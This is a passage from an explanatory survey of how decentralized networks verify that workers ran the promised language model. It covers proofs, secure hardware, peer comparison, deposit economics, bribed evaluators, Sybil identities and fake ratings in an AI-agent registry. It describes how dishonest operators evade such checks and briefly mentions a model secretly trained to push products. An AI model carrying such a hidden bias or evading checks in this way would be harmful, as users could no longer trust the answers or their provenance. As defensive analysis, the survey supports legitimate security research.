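Until recently these proofs were far too slow for language models. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate by Ong and colleagues that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days. They multiplied the time for one proof by the number of tokens, whereas newer systems prove thousands of tokens together. Speeds still vary widely. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports times for DeepProve on ordinary processors, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports times for an older system, zkLLM. Solberg describes Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve.

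| System | What it proved | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProve, 32 processor threads | GPT-2 Small, 16 tokens | 104 seconds |
| DeepProve, 32 processor threads | GPT-2 Large, 16 tokens | 526 seconds |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B, one run | 388 seconds |
| Sable, one graphics processor | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| Sable, one graphics processor | Qwen2.5-32B, 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds |
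| FlashProve, one graphics processor | Llama 4 Maverick, 24 passages of 1,024 tokens | about 220 seconds, from its reported speed |

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it covers. Solberg estimates that the proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, which would put the computation itself at about 0.15 cents. An extra 6.4 cents is a lot for a chat message but very little for a disputed medical or legal document. The proof is 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core, while a zkLLM proof is 183 kilobytes and takes a little over two seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a protocol that needs much less computation, in which the worker commits to the whole calculation within milliseconds but reveals only selected parts of it.

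The proof covers a slightly different model from the one most people use. Sable's equations work with whole numbers, so Solberg converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, and the provider has to serve the converted version. On a standard text, the converted model's most likely next token differed from the original's at 13.7% of positions. Quality changed less, with two converted Qwen3 models scoring within 1.7 points of the originals on a general-knowledge test and a school math test.

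Sable also isn't zero-knowledge, so its proofs reveal some information about the calculation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a closed model's parameters, so the system suits models that are already public. FlashProve keeps the parameters hidden and can handle a much larger model, but by default it checks only one token per passage. It also doesn't check how each token was picked from the likely ones, and it accepts an answer that the provider has cut short as complete.

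*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid the whole-number version. The provider runs its normal software, records the calculation and, to save work, proves only random samples of it afterwards. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit from 50% to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving work. Even with sampling, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

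These proofs require no trust in the worker, but they require trust in the cryptography and the software that implements it. The customer must also know which model the commitment stands for. Anyone can check this for a public model by recomputing the commitment from the published parameters. With a closed model, customers can confirm that the same model answered every time, but they have to take the company's word that it is the advertised one.

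### Secure hardware

Trusted hardware can provide similar assurance with much less overhead. Some recent processors have a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. In a procedure called *attestation*, the chip hashes the code of a program when it starts there and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The customer checks the signature, compares the hash with that of the published software, and then sends the prompt over an encrypted connection. If the software also checks a hash of the model's parameters, the attestation covers the model as well.

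Cai and colleagues found that the protection reduced the throughput of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an Nvidia H100 by 2.9% when the model handled 64 requests at once, and by 15% when it handled one. The lower figure is more relevant because providers usually serve many customers at once. Unlike repeating the job on other people's computers, the method can also keep the prompt secret from the machine's owner.

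Song points out that trusting the chip's manufacturer means relying on its secret keys, its built-in software and the chip's resistance to indirect leaks, such as patterns in its timing. The customer must also trust whoever has physical access to the machine. Since 2025, researchers have published attacks that use such access to get around protections of this kind. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the protection Nvidia promises for the H100 does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. A large data center can restrict access with guards and locked doors, but in a decentralized network the person with physical access is often the worker whom the attestation is meant to check.

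Few workers could use the method. The H100 was the first Nvidia graphics processor to support it, and it costs far more than a gaming computer. A network that required such hardware would exclude many of the idle home machines that decentralized AI is meant to use.

### Comparing workers with one another

A network without secure chips or computation-heavy proofs can still compare workers' answers and look for outliers. *Trust, but verify* (Yuan, Snewin and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach for Gaia, a network in which groups of workers, sometimes more than 1,000, promise to run the same model with the same reference documents. Evaluators send every worker in a group the same questions. Software converts each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, so answers with similar meanings have similar lists. A worker whose lists differ greatly from the rest may be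 running the wrong model, and the network can suspend it or take its stake.

Yuan and colleagues tested the idea on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and two sizes of Google's Gemma. They asked each model 20 factual questions, 25 times each. They report that the average answers of different models differed by 32 to 65 times the variation within any one model.

That comparison is misleading because it divides a distance across all 1,536 numbers by the typical variation in only one of them. To put both on the same scale, we multiply the variation by the square root of 1,536, or about 39. A typical answer from the larger Gemma then lies about 0.17 from that model's average, while the two Gemmas' averages are only 0.16 apart. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of which Gemma wrote it. Averaging 25 answers reduces the random variation to a fifth, so we can still tell the models apart, but the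 distance between the two Gemmas is only two or three times what chance alone would produce.

Yuan and colleagues didn't test quantized copies. Gaia's comparison would probably miss these copies, since the classifiers in Cai and colleagues' study couldn't recognize them from thousands of examples. A worker might also learn to recognize the test questions, which come from a set that the group's owner supplies.

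Gaia's method needs most of the workers in a group to be honest. If most of them switch to the same cheaper model, the honest workers become the outliers and the network punishes them. The method also depends on the evaluators, each of whom must be approved by the organization that governs Gaia. *PlanetServe* (2025) avoids relying on the workers' honesty by giving every member of an evaluation committee its own copy of the model. The committee sends each worker different questions and calculates how likely the promised model would have been to give the worker's answers. More than two thirds of the committee must sign each change to a worker's reputation, so the customer has to trust the committee instead of the worker's peers.

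Yuan and colleagues reject cryptographic proofs partly because they believe a worker could fake one if the model is public. But these proofs don't depend on secret parameters. Even with a public model, a worker can produce a valid proof only by doing the promised calculation, so it can't save computation by cheating.

### The methods compared

| Method | What a successful check shows | Added cost | Whom the user must still trust |
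|---|---|---|---|
| Activation fingerprints (TOPLOC) | The promised model processed the answer, within a rounding tolerance | 258 bytes per 32 tokens and one fast pass through the model | An evaluator that has the model and reads the prompt |
| Re-running with a tolerance (VeriLLM) | Most of the chosen evaluators got similar activations | About 1% to 3% per evaluator | An honest majority of evaluators, or one that can prove an error |
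| Re-running with identical arithmetic (Verde) | All the chosen workers got exactly the same result, or a referee found the error | About four times one ordinary run for an 8-billion-parameter model | At least one of the chosen workers |
| Cryptographic proofs (Sable) | The committed model, in a whole-number version, produced the answer | 41 to 50 times the computation | The cryptography and its software, and the provider's description of a closed model |
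| Secure hardware | The expected software ran on a genuine chip | About 3% of output on a busy machine | The chip's manufacturer and anyone with physical access |
| Comparison with peers (Gaia) | The worker's answers resemble those of most others | Repeated test questions to every worker | Most workers in the group and the approved evaluators |

None of these methods is ideal for the publisher with a manuscript to summarize. Secure hardware offers the best privacy, but the worker may own the machine. A cryptographic proof for a public model gives the strongest evidence, but it costs at least 40 times as much. A network of home computers will probably have to rely on random re-running, so its protection also depends on how often it checks and how large a deposit it requires.

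Even a perfect check only establishes which model ran. If the publisher receives a valid proof that Qwen2.5-32B wrote the summary, the summary may still describe a chapter that the model made up. A worker would also pass the check by running a promised model that gives dangerous medical advice, or one whose developer secretly trained it to recommend certain products. The worker would fail if it secretly substituted a safer model.

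## How much checking makes cheating unprofitable?

Many networks check only a random sample of jobs and deter cheating with deposits that cheaters can lose if caught. Cheating therefore usually brings a small gain but occasionally a large loss.

### The smallest deposit that works

Suppose a worker gains *g* by cheating on a job. The network checks the job with probability *p*, and a check exposes the cheating with probability *d*, so the chance of getting caught is *pd*. A worker that gets caught loses both the gain and a deposit *S*. Its average profit from cheating is

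(1 − *pd*)*g* − *pdS*,

which is negative when

*S* > *g*(1 − *pd*) / (*pd*).

If cheating saves a worker 1 cent, the network checks 1% of jobs, and a check exposes 90% of cheating, then *pd* is 0.009. The deposit must therefore exceed 0.991 / 0.009 cents, or about $1.10. If the network checks 10% of jobs, a deposit of about 10 cents is enough. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a service secured by workers' stakes, uses the same condition. Lin and Zhang assume that a worker keeps the gain even when it is caught, because nobody can take back the electricity it saved. That would raise the deposit in this example by only a cent.

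The detection rate depends on how the worker cheats. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) tested a check that compares a participant's answers with the results of rerunning the same step. A dishonest participant who answered the questions confidently but falsely passed the check in 26 of 29 trials when the step was rerun once, and in 27 of 29 when it was rerun five times. At a detection rate of 10%, the $1.10 deposit would have to rise to about $10. Workers will look for the kind of cheating that the checks are worst at detecting, so a network should base its deposit on the detection rate for that kind, not on the average.

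### What false alarms cost honest workers

Rounding can make honest reruns differ, so a check may flag an honest worker. If this happens in a share *f* of checks on honest jobs, the worker loses *pfS* per job on average. With the smallest sufficient deposit, this loss is almost exactly *g* × *f*/*d*. It doesn't depend on the checking rate, because a network that checks more often raises more false alarms but needs a smaller deposit. Changing the deposit or the checking rate therefore can't fix a check that flags too many honest workers.

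In the example, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% costs an honest worker about 0.001 cents per job. If the worker's profit is 0.1 cents per job, that is about 1% of it. A false-alarm rate of 10% costs the worker 0.11 cents per job, which is more than the entire profit.

False-alarm rates can be very low on identical hardware. *EigenAI* reports that 10,000 runs on two computers with Nvidia H100 processors gave exactly the same results, which suggests a false-alarm rate below about 0.03% on those machines. But results from an H100 and an older A100 never matched exactly, so an evaluator with the other type of processor would flag every honest job. EigenAI therefore requires the same type of processor throughout a deployment, which would be difficult in a network of home computers.

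### Proof of Sampling

*Proof of Sampling* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) describes an early protocol based on random checks. A randomly chosen worker runs the job. With a fixed probability, the network then picks one or more evaluators, who run the same job without seeing the worker's result. If all the results match, everyone gets paid. If they don't, the participants vote on who was wrong, and whoever was dishonest loses a deposit.

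With one evaluator per check, honesty is the most profitable choice for everyone if

*p* > *C* / ((1 − *r*)(*R* + *S*)),

where *C* is the cost of the computation, *R* is the payment and *r* is the share of the network that a group of conspirators controls. This is essentially the earlier condition. The gain is the computing cost, the worker loses its payment as well as its deposit, and the detection rate is 1 − *r* because an evaluator in the group won't report the cheating. In Zhang and Wang's example, the payment is 1.2 times the computing cost, the deposit is 150 times the computing cost, and the conspirators control 10% of the network. Checking 0.735% of jobs is then enough.

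The protocol assumes that honest results always match, so it makes no allowance for false alarms. To make them match, Zhang and Wang would use arithmetic that gives the same result on every machine. The protocol also requires two thirds of the participants to agree on a verdict in a dispute, so the economic guarantee still depends on most voters being honest.

### Using unpaid earnings as the deposit

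In Lin and Zhang's design, a worker caught cheating loses a small bond and all the pay frozen during the seven-day waiting period, rather than a large deposit made in advance. Cheating is unprofitable if the chance of getting caught times this total loss is at least as large as the gain from cheating. Busy workers have more money frozen, so the network can check a smaller share of their jobs.

For example, a worker that does 2,000 jobs a day has 14,000 payments frozen. Lin and Zhang assume that cheating on a job gains the worker as much as the job pays. With a detection rate of 90%, the network has to check one job in 12,600, which they double to one in 6,300 for safety. This comes to 0.32 checks a day, or about one every three days. A worker with ten times as many jobs needs the same number of checks, because it also has ten times as much money frozen. A home computer that does one job a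 day needs the same number too, but the network would then be rerunning almost a third of its work.

New workers have no pay frozen yet, so the network always checks their first job and then checks less often as their unpaid earnings grow. A worker that does 2,000 jobs a day goes through about 21 checks before a full week's pay is frozen. Its bond can be as small as 11% of one payment.

Lin and Zhang's central result is that whether such a network is possible depends on *f*/*d*, the ratio of the false-alarm rate to the share of cheating that checks expose. If honest workers will accept losing at most 1% of their income to false alarms, and checks expose 90% of cheating, the false-alarm rate can't exceed 0.9%. Doubling the checks for safety lowers that limit to 0.45%. With doubled checks, an honest worker would lose a week's pay about once every nine years if the false-alarm rate were 0.1%,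 and about once a month, or 22% of its income, if the rate were 10%.

The proof that cheating is unprofitable has a gap because it relies on the assumption that a worker can't cheat again once a check catches it. In practice, the worker can keep cheating until the verdict arrives, and it can lose its frozen pay only once. Doubling the checks makes up for this if verdicts take at most three and a half days. If they take longer, cheating on every job can be profitable, even if every verdict arrives within the seven days.

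The gain from cheating may also be larger than Lin and Zhang assume. BeeNet, their live example, pays owners 5.6 cents per million output tokens. Lin and Zhang estimate that a graphics card handling one request at a time uses 7.8 cents of electricity to produce that many tokens, so a worker that made up its answers could save more on electricity than the job pays.

The design also requires that the frozen pay be worth something to the worker, that the operator pay out and confiscate money as agreed, and that evaluators not collude with workers. Lin and Zhang list all three as open problems. They also want researchers to measure false alarms on different graphics cards, count the time and reputation that honest workers lose to these alarms, and put a limit on what workers can earn from cheating outside the network.

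### Why check if nobody cheats?

Evaluators also pay for their own computation. If the deposits work and nobody cheats, every check ends with the verdict "correct", so an evaluator can save money by giving that verdict without checking. But once evaluators stop checking, workers can cheat without being caught. *Demystifying incentives in the consensus computer* (Luu, Teutsch and colleagues, 2015) called this problem the *verifier's dilemma*.

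Participants can skip checks even when checking takes little computation. In July 2015, participants with about half of Bitcoin's computing power were adding blocks (batches of entries) to the ledger without fully checking the earlier ones. When a small participant produced an invalid block, they added more blocks after it.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, proved that no payment scheme can solve the problem if checking costs anything and evaluators report only "success" or "fail". If workers are always honest, an evaluator that skips the check gives the same report as one that checks, at lower cost. Proof of Sampling avoids this by making evaluators submit their own results. An evaluator that hasn't run the model has nothing to submit, unless it can copy someone else's result.

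Rewarding evaluators with the deposits of workers they catch doesn't eliminate cheating. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) calculates how often self-interested participants would cheat and check in rollups, systems that process a blockchain's transactions elsewhere and accept the results unless somebody proves an error. Suppose a check costs *C*, and an evaluator earns *R* for finding a false result and loses *L* for missing one. Checking is worthwhile only if at least *C* / (*R* + *L*) of the results are false. If a check costs 1 cent, the reward is $1.10 and there is no penalty for a miss, that is one result in 110. A larger deposit discourages cheating, but evaluators then check less often because they have less to find.

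*opML* (2024) describes an AI service that works like a rollup and has the same problem. Zhang and Wang estimate that undetected fraud would affect 0.98% of its results if an evaluator who catches a cheat earns 100 times the cost of running the model. At that rate, a customer who sends 50 requests a day would receive a fraudulent answer about every two days.

### Planting errors for evaluators to find

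A network can keep evaluators working by planting false results. TrueBit, a system for outsourcing computation described in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019), does this in about one task in 1,000:

1. The worker prepares a correct answer and a wrong one, and posts a hash of each.
2. A random number, which the worker couldn't have known in advance, determines which answer it must present.
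3. An evaluator that reports a planted error wins a jackpot. The worker then reveals the correct answer, so the customer still gets it.

The jackpot has to cover the cost of all the checks that find nothing. If a check costs 1 cent and one task in 1,000 contains a planted error, the jackpot must be at least $10. Customers fund it through a surcharge that TrueBit's designers estimated at 500% to 5,000% of the task's cost, so a 1-cent job would cost between 6 and 51 cents. The surcharge is so high partly because TrueBit is meant to attract several evaluators to every task. If a network checked only 1% of jobs and planted its errors among those, the jackpots would add about 0.01 cents per job for each evaluator.

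Planted errors also have to be as hard to find as real ones. Zhao and colleagues point out that if a planted job is wrong from beginning to end, an evaluator can find the error by checking a small part and skipping the rest. Their scheme for checking model training uses harmless marks instead of errors. The worker trains some stages with one of two alternative random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in training), and evaluators earn a reward for reporting which stages these are and which seed the worker used. If a fifth of the stages carry marks, the reward for each must be more than 11 times the cost of rerunning a stage. The marks also make cheating easier to hide, because a worker can pass off a fake stage as a marked one. The fake stage then has a 50% chance of getting past an evaluator, who will usually test only one of the two seeds. *SEDULity* (2025) uses similar marks in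 a blockchain whose participants train models.

In *Looking for Attention*, Lee (2025) proposes a test for rollups that doesn't need planted errors or marks. A program on the blockchain occasionally picks an evaluator and requires it to submit two intermediate values that only somebody who had done the calculation would know. An evaluator that doesn't answer in time pays a penalty. In Lee's model, testing in fewer than 1% of rounds, with a penalty below $1,000, is enough to keep evaluators working.

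### Where the calculation breaks down

Deposits don't deter workers from stealing prompts. A worker can copy a customer's manuscript and sell it while still running the promised model, so rerunning the job won't reveal the theft. Since the detection rate is zero, the worker keeps the deposit, however large it is.

The gain from a false result can also be far larger than the payment for the job. Suppose a falsified safety test lets a company release a model early and earn an extra $1 million. With checks on 1% of jobs and a detection rate of 90%, the deposit would have to be $110 million. If the network checked every safety test, about $111,000 would be enough. It therefore makes sense to check rare, important results every time and cheap, routine jobs at random. Even so, the network has to guess how much someone could gain from a false result. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*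 acknowledges that no penalty can deter every such attack, because the system can't estimate the effects a false result has outside the system.

A deposit held in tokens loses value when the token price falls, so the network has to check more jobs to keep cheating unprofitable. If the price falls by 60%, a $1.10 deposit is worth 44 cents, and the network has to check about 2.5% of jobs instead of 1%. Mamageishvili and Felten note that a security failure can lower the tokens' value. This costs an attacker who owns tokens money, but it also reduces the value of every other worker's deposit.

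Penalties can shrink too, because many systems take only part of a worker's stake at a time. A 20% penalty on a stake of $5.50 is $1.10 for the first offense but 88 cents for the second. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, show that constant cheating can then be profitable even if the first penalty is just large enough to deter cheating once. In one of their examples, a 3.8% larger penalty makes constant cheating unprofitable. They also report that constant cheating would raise a worker's profit by 1.5% to 8% in three existing designs, including EigenAI and VeriLLM, but their figures contradict this. They put stakes at 1,000 or more times the reward for a round. If the network checks 1% of the work and takes 20% of the stake, a cheating worker at first loses an average of twice the reward per round but saves at most 40% of the reward.

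Workers who are about to leave are harder to deter because they have no future income to protect and can cheat and withdraw their stake before a verdict arrives. Shang and colleagues propose keeping part of the stake at risk for up to 200 days after a withdrawal request. Taking the whole stake at the first offense would deter cheating more strongly, but an honest worker would lose the whole stake after a single false alarm.

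Finally, an evaluator may be working with the worker. If conspirators run half the machines and the network picks one evaluator at random, the detection rate in the first example falls from 90% to 45%, and the necessary deposit doubles to about $2.20. A worker can also bribe an evaluator it has never met. The worker benefits from paying 50 cents to avoid losing a $1.10 deposit, and 50 cents is far more than the evaluator would normally earn for checking a 1-cent job. Evaluators therefore need deposits of their own, and somebody has to check some of their verdicts. *TAO* (2025) combines random checks with challenges from volunteers, whom a worker can't easily bribe because it doesn't know who they are.

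If evaluators receive the deposits of workers they catch, a party that runs both a worker and an evaluator can report itself and get its money back. Mamageishvili and Felten explain that systems prevent this by destroying part of each confiscated deposit. If half is destroyed, the deposit must be $2.20 to ensure that a worker caught cheating loses at least $1.10. The network can't easily tell how large a deposit would deter conspirators, because they can hide how many machines they run by registering each one under a different name.

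## What stops one operator from posing as many?

A network that assigns a job to five evaluators identifies them by their cryptographic keys, and one operator may hold all five. Repeating the work then provides no protection, because the same operator gives every answer. A permissionless network lets people join without the identity documents a bank would require.

### Why fake identities are hard to rule out

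Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a large network can't rule out fake identities unless it relies on a trusted authority. Without one, a member can check whether two newcomers are separate only by testing them itself or by taking the word of members it has already accepted.

The test must require more than one participant can do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time an ordinary computer needs for one. But an operator whose machine is 50 times as powerful as the weakest one the network admits can pass under 50 names, and a harder test would shut out the weakest honest members. The network also has to test everybody at the same time. If it tests newcomers one after another, a single computer can pass under any number of names by taking each test in turn.

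Storage is a partial exception. A network can give each member a different large file and keep requesting random pieces of it, so an operator with 50 names needs 50 times the disk space for as long as it keeps those names. But the files take up most of the space members could otherwise use for real work.

Accepting newcomers on other members' word is riskier still. Suppose a network accepts any newcomer that five members vouch for. An operator that gets five names past the test can use them to vouch for thousands more. Even an operator with one weak computer can get many names accepted if members run their tests at different times. With 100 honest members, it can present one name to the first five, another to the next five, and so on, until it has 20 names that five members each have vouched for.

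Douceur concluded that a network without an authority is safe from this attack only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone at the same time, and a newcomer needs more members to vouch for it than there are dishonest or faulty members in the whole system. No large network can meet these conditions in practice.

Some networks rely on an authority without making this explicit. Douceur's example is a storage system that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so depended on the organization that allocates them. A change in how internet addresses work could remove this protection even if the storage system stayed the same. An explicit authority is safer but takes more work to run. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, it has to make sure that nobody gets two certificates, which in practice means checking by hand or in person.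 It also has to cancel lost and stolen certificates. A joint audit that admits only known members can do this work, but a network of thousands of anonymous home computers probably can't.

### What can replace an identity check

Most open networks tie influence to a scarce resource instead of trying to count people, so an operator who uses many names needs more of that resource.

A stake requirement limits how many names an operator can hold by how much money it has. If each name requires $1,000 in tokens, 100 names require $100,000, though the operator gets the tokens back when it leaves. Anyone rich enough can still buy influence, and a few holders may end up with most of it. Rules that favor small holders give operators a reason again to split their stake among many names. If voting weight grows with the square root of stake, 100 tokens have a weight of 10 under one name but a total weight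 of 100 when divided among 100 names. Paying every evaluator the same fee also rewards splitting.

Computational puzzles can limit how many names an operator maintains by requiring processor time for each one. *Mitigation of Sybil-based Poisoning Attacks in Permissionless Decentralized Learning* (Mosqueda González, Hasan and Brunie, 2025) describes a network whose participants train a model together. In every round, each participant must solve a puzzle before the network considers its contribution. The puzzle's steps must be done in order, so adding a second processor doesn't speed it up. But the second processor can solve another puzzle at the same time, so an operator with 1,000 processors can maintain about 1,000 names.

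The network makes a participant's puzzle easier after each contribution that passes a filter for suspicious updates, to reduce the burden on honest participants. An attacker can get the same reduction by behaving well at first, so the reduction has to be small. Each accepted contribution multiplies the difficulty by (*T* − α) / (*T* − 1), where *T* is the number of rounds and α is how many times more names an attacker can build up than it could at full difficulty. With 100 rounds and α = 2, an honest participant still faces about 60% of the original difficulty after 50 rounds of accepted contributions.

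In their experiment, Mosqueda González and colleagues tested the filter, but not whether puzzles keep fake identities out. They fixed the number of malicious participants at 33 out of 100, set the filter to cope with 40, and left the worst-case attack on the discount for later work. The filter failed against one attack, in which each malicious participant trained its own model on wrongly labeled text messages, and the network produced an almost useless spam detector.

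*Proof of personhood* allows each person only one account. Idena, a blockchain launched in 2019, aimed to give each person one vote and one share of the rewards. Every one to three weeks, all its users had to solve six picture puzzles within the same two minutes, so hardly anyone could keep more than one account going. Idena also locked 20% of each account's earnings. Even after selling an account, the original owner could withdraw this money and destroy the account, which made accounts risky to buy.

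Idena's puzzles kept out bots until at least May 2022, but people rented out their accounts and, with them, their votes. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman found in *Compressed to 0* that "puppeteers" paid participants to keep proving that they were human and to hand over their secret keys. Rewards of $2 to $14 per session made this worthwhile. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of the accounts and the distribution of about 48% of the rewards. The finding is more credible because Nikulin is a founder of Idena and had little reason to exaggerate its failure. The same problem applies to networks that scan people's eyes or faces, since a person can pass the scan and then give somebody else the key.

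Reputation systems limit the influence of fake identities by requiring each one to build a record of good work. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes another network for training models together, in which participants with better records have more influence. A participant's reputation is its share of good results, with recent results counting more. New identities start at 0.5 out of 1 and must wait 100 cycles before they can take part in important votes. In a test with 300 fake identities, the network reached the right verdict on 84.2% of model updates, compared with 62.8% for voting by computing power and 47.6% for voting by stake.

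A patient operator can register its names early and behave well until those names have built up good reputations. Under the paper's formula, a participant with a perfect long-term record can submit 13 bad results in a row before its reputation falls below a newcomer's. The method also needs a reliable way to recognize good work. Jia and colleagues use a public set of labeled images for this and limit their claims to tasks with checkable answers.

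Capability tests could limit how many names one operator holds by requiring hardware for each. Jia and colleagues have participants prove the power of their graphics processors in short trials, for example by running a model for ten seconds. These trials are meant to catch exaggerated claims and would not count machines reliably. If the network tested each name for ten seconds once an hour, at different times, one processor could pass the tests for 360 names. Testing every name at once would prevent this, but an operator could still rent more processors for the few seconds of the test, and a data center would still look like many home computers.

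### When extra names bring no advantage

Some ways of combining answers make extra names useless even if they are free. *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2024) studies a program that asks several workers to calculate the same number. Honest answers vary slightly because of rounding and other approximations, but only within a known limit. If the highest and lowest answers are too far apart, the program rejects them all. Otherwise, it returns the midpoint of these two and ignores the rest.

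Suppose the true value is 100, one honest worker reports it correctly, and the program accepts answers that span up to 6 points. An attacker with one worker reports 105, so the result is the midpoint, 102.5. If the attacker reports 105 under nine more names, the result is still 102.5, whereas the average would be about 104.5 and the median 105. Sending answers on both sides of the truth doesn't help either. Adding a report of 95 would widen the range to 10 points, so the program would reject everything. Adding a report of 99 would pass, but it would lower the result to 102, closer to the truth.

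The attacker wants a large error, but it also wants the program to accept its answers, because rejected answers earn no pay and have no influence. It knows how wide a range the program allows and chooses its reports accordingly, and the program's designer anticipates this when setting the range. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues proved that the outcome of these choices, the *equilibrium*, is the same for one fake worker as for any larger number.

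The proof assumes that at least one worker is honest, that the designer knows how far honest answers can stray, and that the attacker benefits when the program accepts the answers. A saboteur who doesn't care about pay can block every result with a single absurd report. The proof also measures the attacker's benefit only by the size of the error and the chance of acceptance. If the network pays each accepted worker, an operator posing as ten workers can still collect ten payments.

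Early work also assumed that the designer knows how the attacker weighs error against acceptance. Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026), in a tutorial also called *Game of Coding*, explain how to find a good range by trial and error without this knowledge, as long as the attacker reacts to each trial without planning ahead. Early work further assumed that the attacker doesn't adapt its errors to the true value. Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise*, proved that adapting them brings no advantage. For any strategy that adapts errors to the true value, the attacker can mix its errors in the same proportions without looking at that value, and get the same average error and chance of acceptance.

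The first fake may do a lot of harm, even if extra fakes add none. In one of the tutorial's examples, honest answers are never off by more than 1, but the best available rule accepts answers 81% of the time with a typical error of about 3.2. In another, the two sides' aims conflict so strongly that the program never accepts anything. Adding honest workers can even make the outcome worse, because the attacker changes its strategy in response.

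The result is most useful for calculations with a known margin of error. It is less useful for the numerical scores evaluators give a summary, because nobody can say in advance how far honest evaluators might disagree.

### A registry where ratings cost less than a cent

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries where AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users) can find and rate one another. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain on January 29, 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined all registrations and ratings on all three blockchains up to May 13, 2026.

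The standard defines three registries. The *Identity Registry* gives each agent a permanent number and a link to a file that describes its services. The *Reputation Registry* stores ratings, each consisting of a number and optional labels such as "uptime". The *Validation Registry* is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as rerunning a job or verifying a cryptographic proof. This registry wasn't yet running on any of the three chains, so users had only the ratings to judge agents by.

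| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left without them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
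| Median cost of submitting a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Few of the registered agents offered a service. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a description. Xiong and colleagues describe the 3%, 4% and 15% in the table as agents with a live service, but they counted services listed in the files, so the share that worked may be lower.

They judged the ratings by four conditions that a trustworthy score has to meet, and found that the registry met none of them:

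- **The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale.** The registry accepts almost any number. Some reviewers used a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100 under the same label, and several hundred ratings on Base were really revenue figures.
- **A few dishonest ratings must not be able to move the score at will.** The registry's own summary is a plain average, so a single extreme number can take it anywhere.
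- **Each rating must reflect a real transaction.** On each chain, at least 98.7% of ratings came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had made any payment of the kind these agents typically accept.
- **Manipulating a score must cost more than it can earn.** The median agent needed just one more rating of 100 to reach an average of 90, so the cost of moving its score was the cost of one rating. On Base, agents with traceable income had received a median of 70 cents, about 259 times that cost.

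The registry stops an account from rating an agent it owns or operates, but an owner can get around this rule by opening another account.

For agents that also had ratings from reviewers who were not flagged, Xiong and colleagues compared scores with and without the flagged ratings. The flagged ratings had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain, and made almost no difference on Base. The more common problem was that an agent had only flagged ratings, which made it appear to have a reputation.

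### Does a shared funder prove a shared owner?

The percentages of flagged reviewers depend on a single clue, the source of each account's first tokens. A new blockchain account is empty, and its owner normally can't submit a rating until another account sends it tokens to pay the fee. An operator who creates 50 accounts will often fund them all from one place, so Xiong and colleagues traced these first payments backward and grouped reviewers whose payments led back to the same account, on one chain or across several.

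Customers of the same exchange might also look like one operator. Many people buy their first tokens on an exchange and withdraw them to a new account. Exchanges commonly pay withdrawals from a few shared accounts, so unrelated customers can have the same first funder. Xiong and colleagues left out funders that were smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but they don't mention leaving out exchanges, and they report no false-alarm rate.

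On BNB Smart Chain, one group of 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, almost three quarters of all those on the chain. They averaged more than 1,000 ratings each, and 73% of their ratings gave a score of exactly 70. This behavior makes it unlikely that they are unrelated customers of the same exchange.

The evidence is weaker on Ethereum. Flagged reviewers there gave fewer than three ratings each on average, while the others gave about 11. This fits both an operator who uses each fake account once or twice and ordinary customers who leave a review or two. The 73.5% figure is therefore better evidence of how many reviewers share a source of funds than of how many are fake.

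The method can also miss fakes. On Base, Xiong and colleagues found 80 accounts that each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 made no transactions afterward. A smart contract had supplied their first tokens, so the first-funder rule alone would not have linked them. The researchers had to trace the person or program behind the contract separately. An operator who knew about the rule could also try to evade it by withdrawing tokens from several exchanges.

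False links would matter more if the registry acted on them. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the total influence of reviewers with a common funder. If the rule treated an exchange as a funder, thousands of its customers might together have only as much influence as one reviewer. To avoid this, the registry would need to recognize exchange accounts or look for further signs of coordination, such as identical ratings in the same order.

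### Raising a score from 80 to 90

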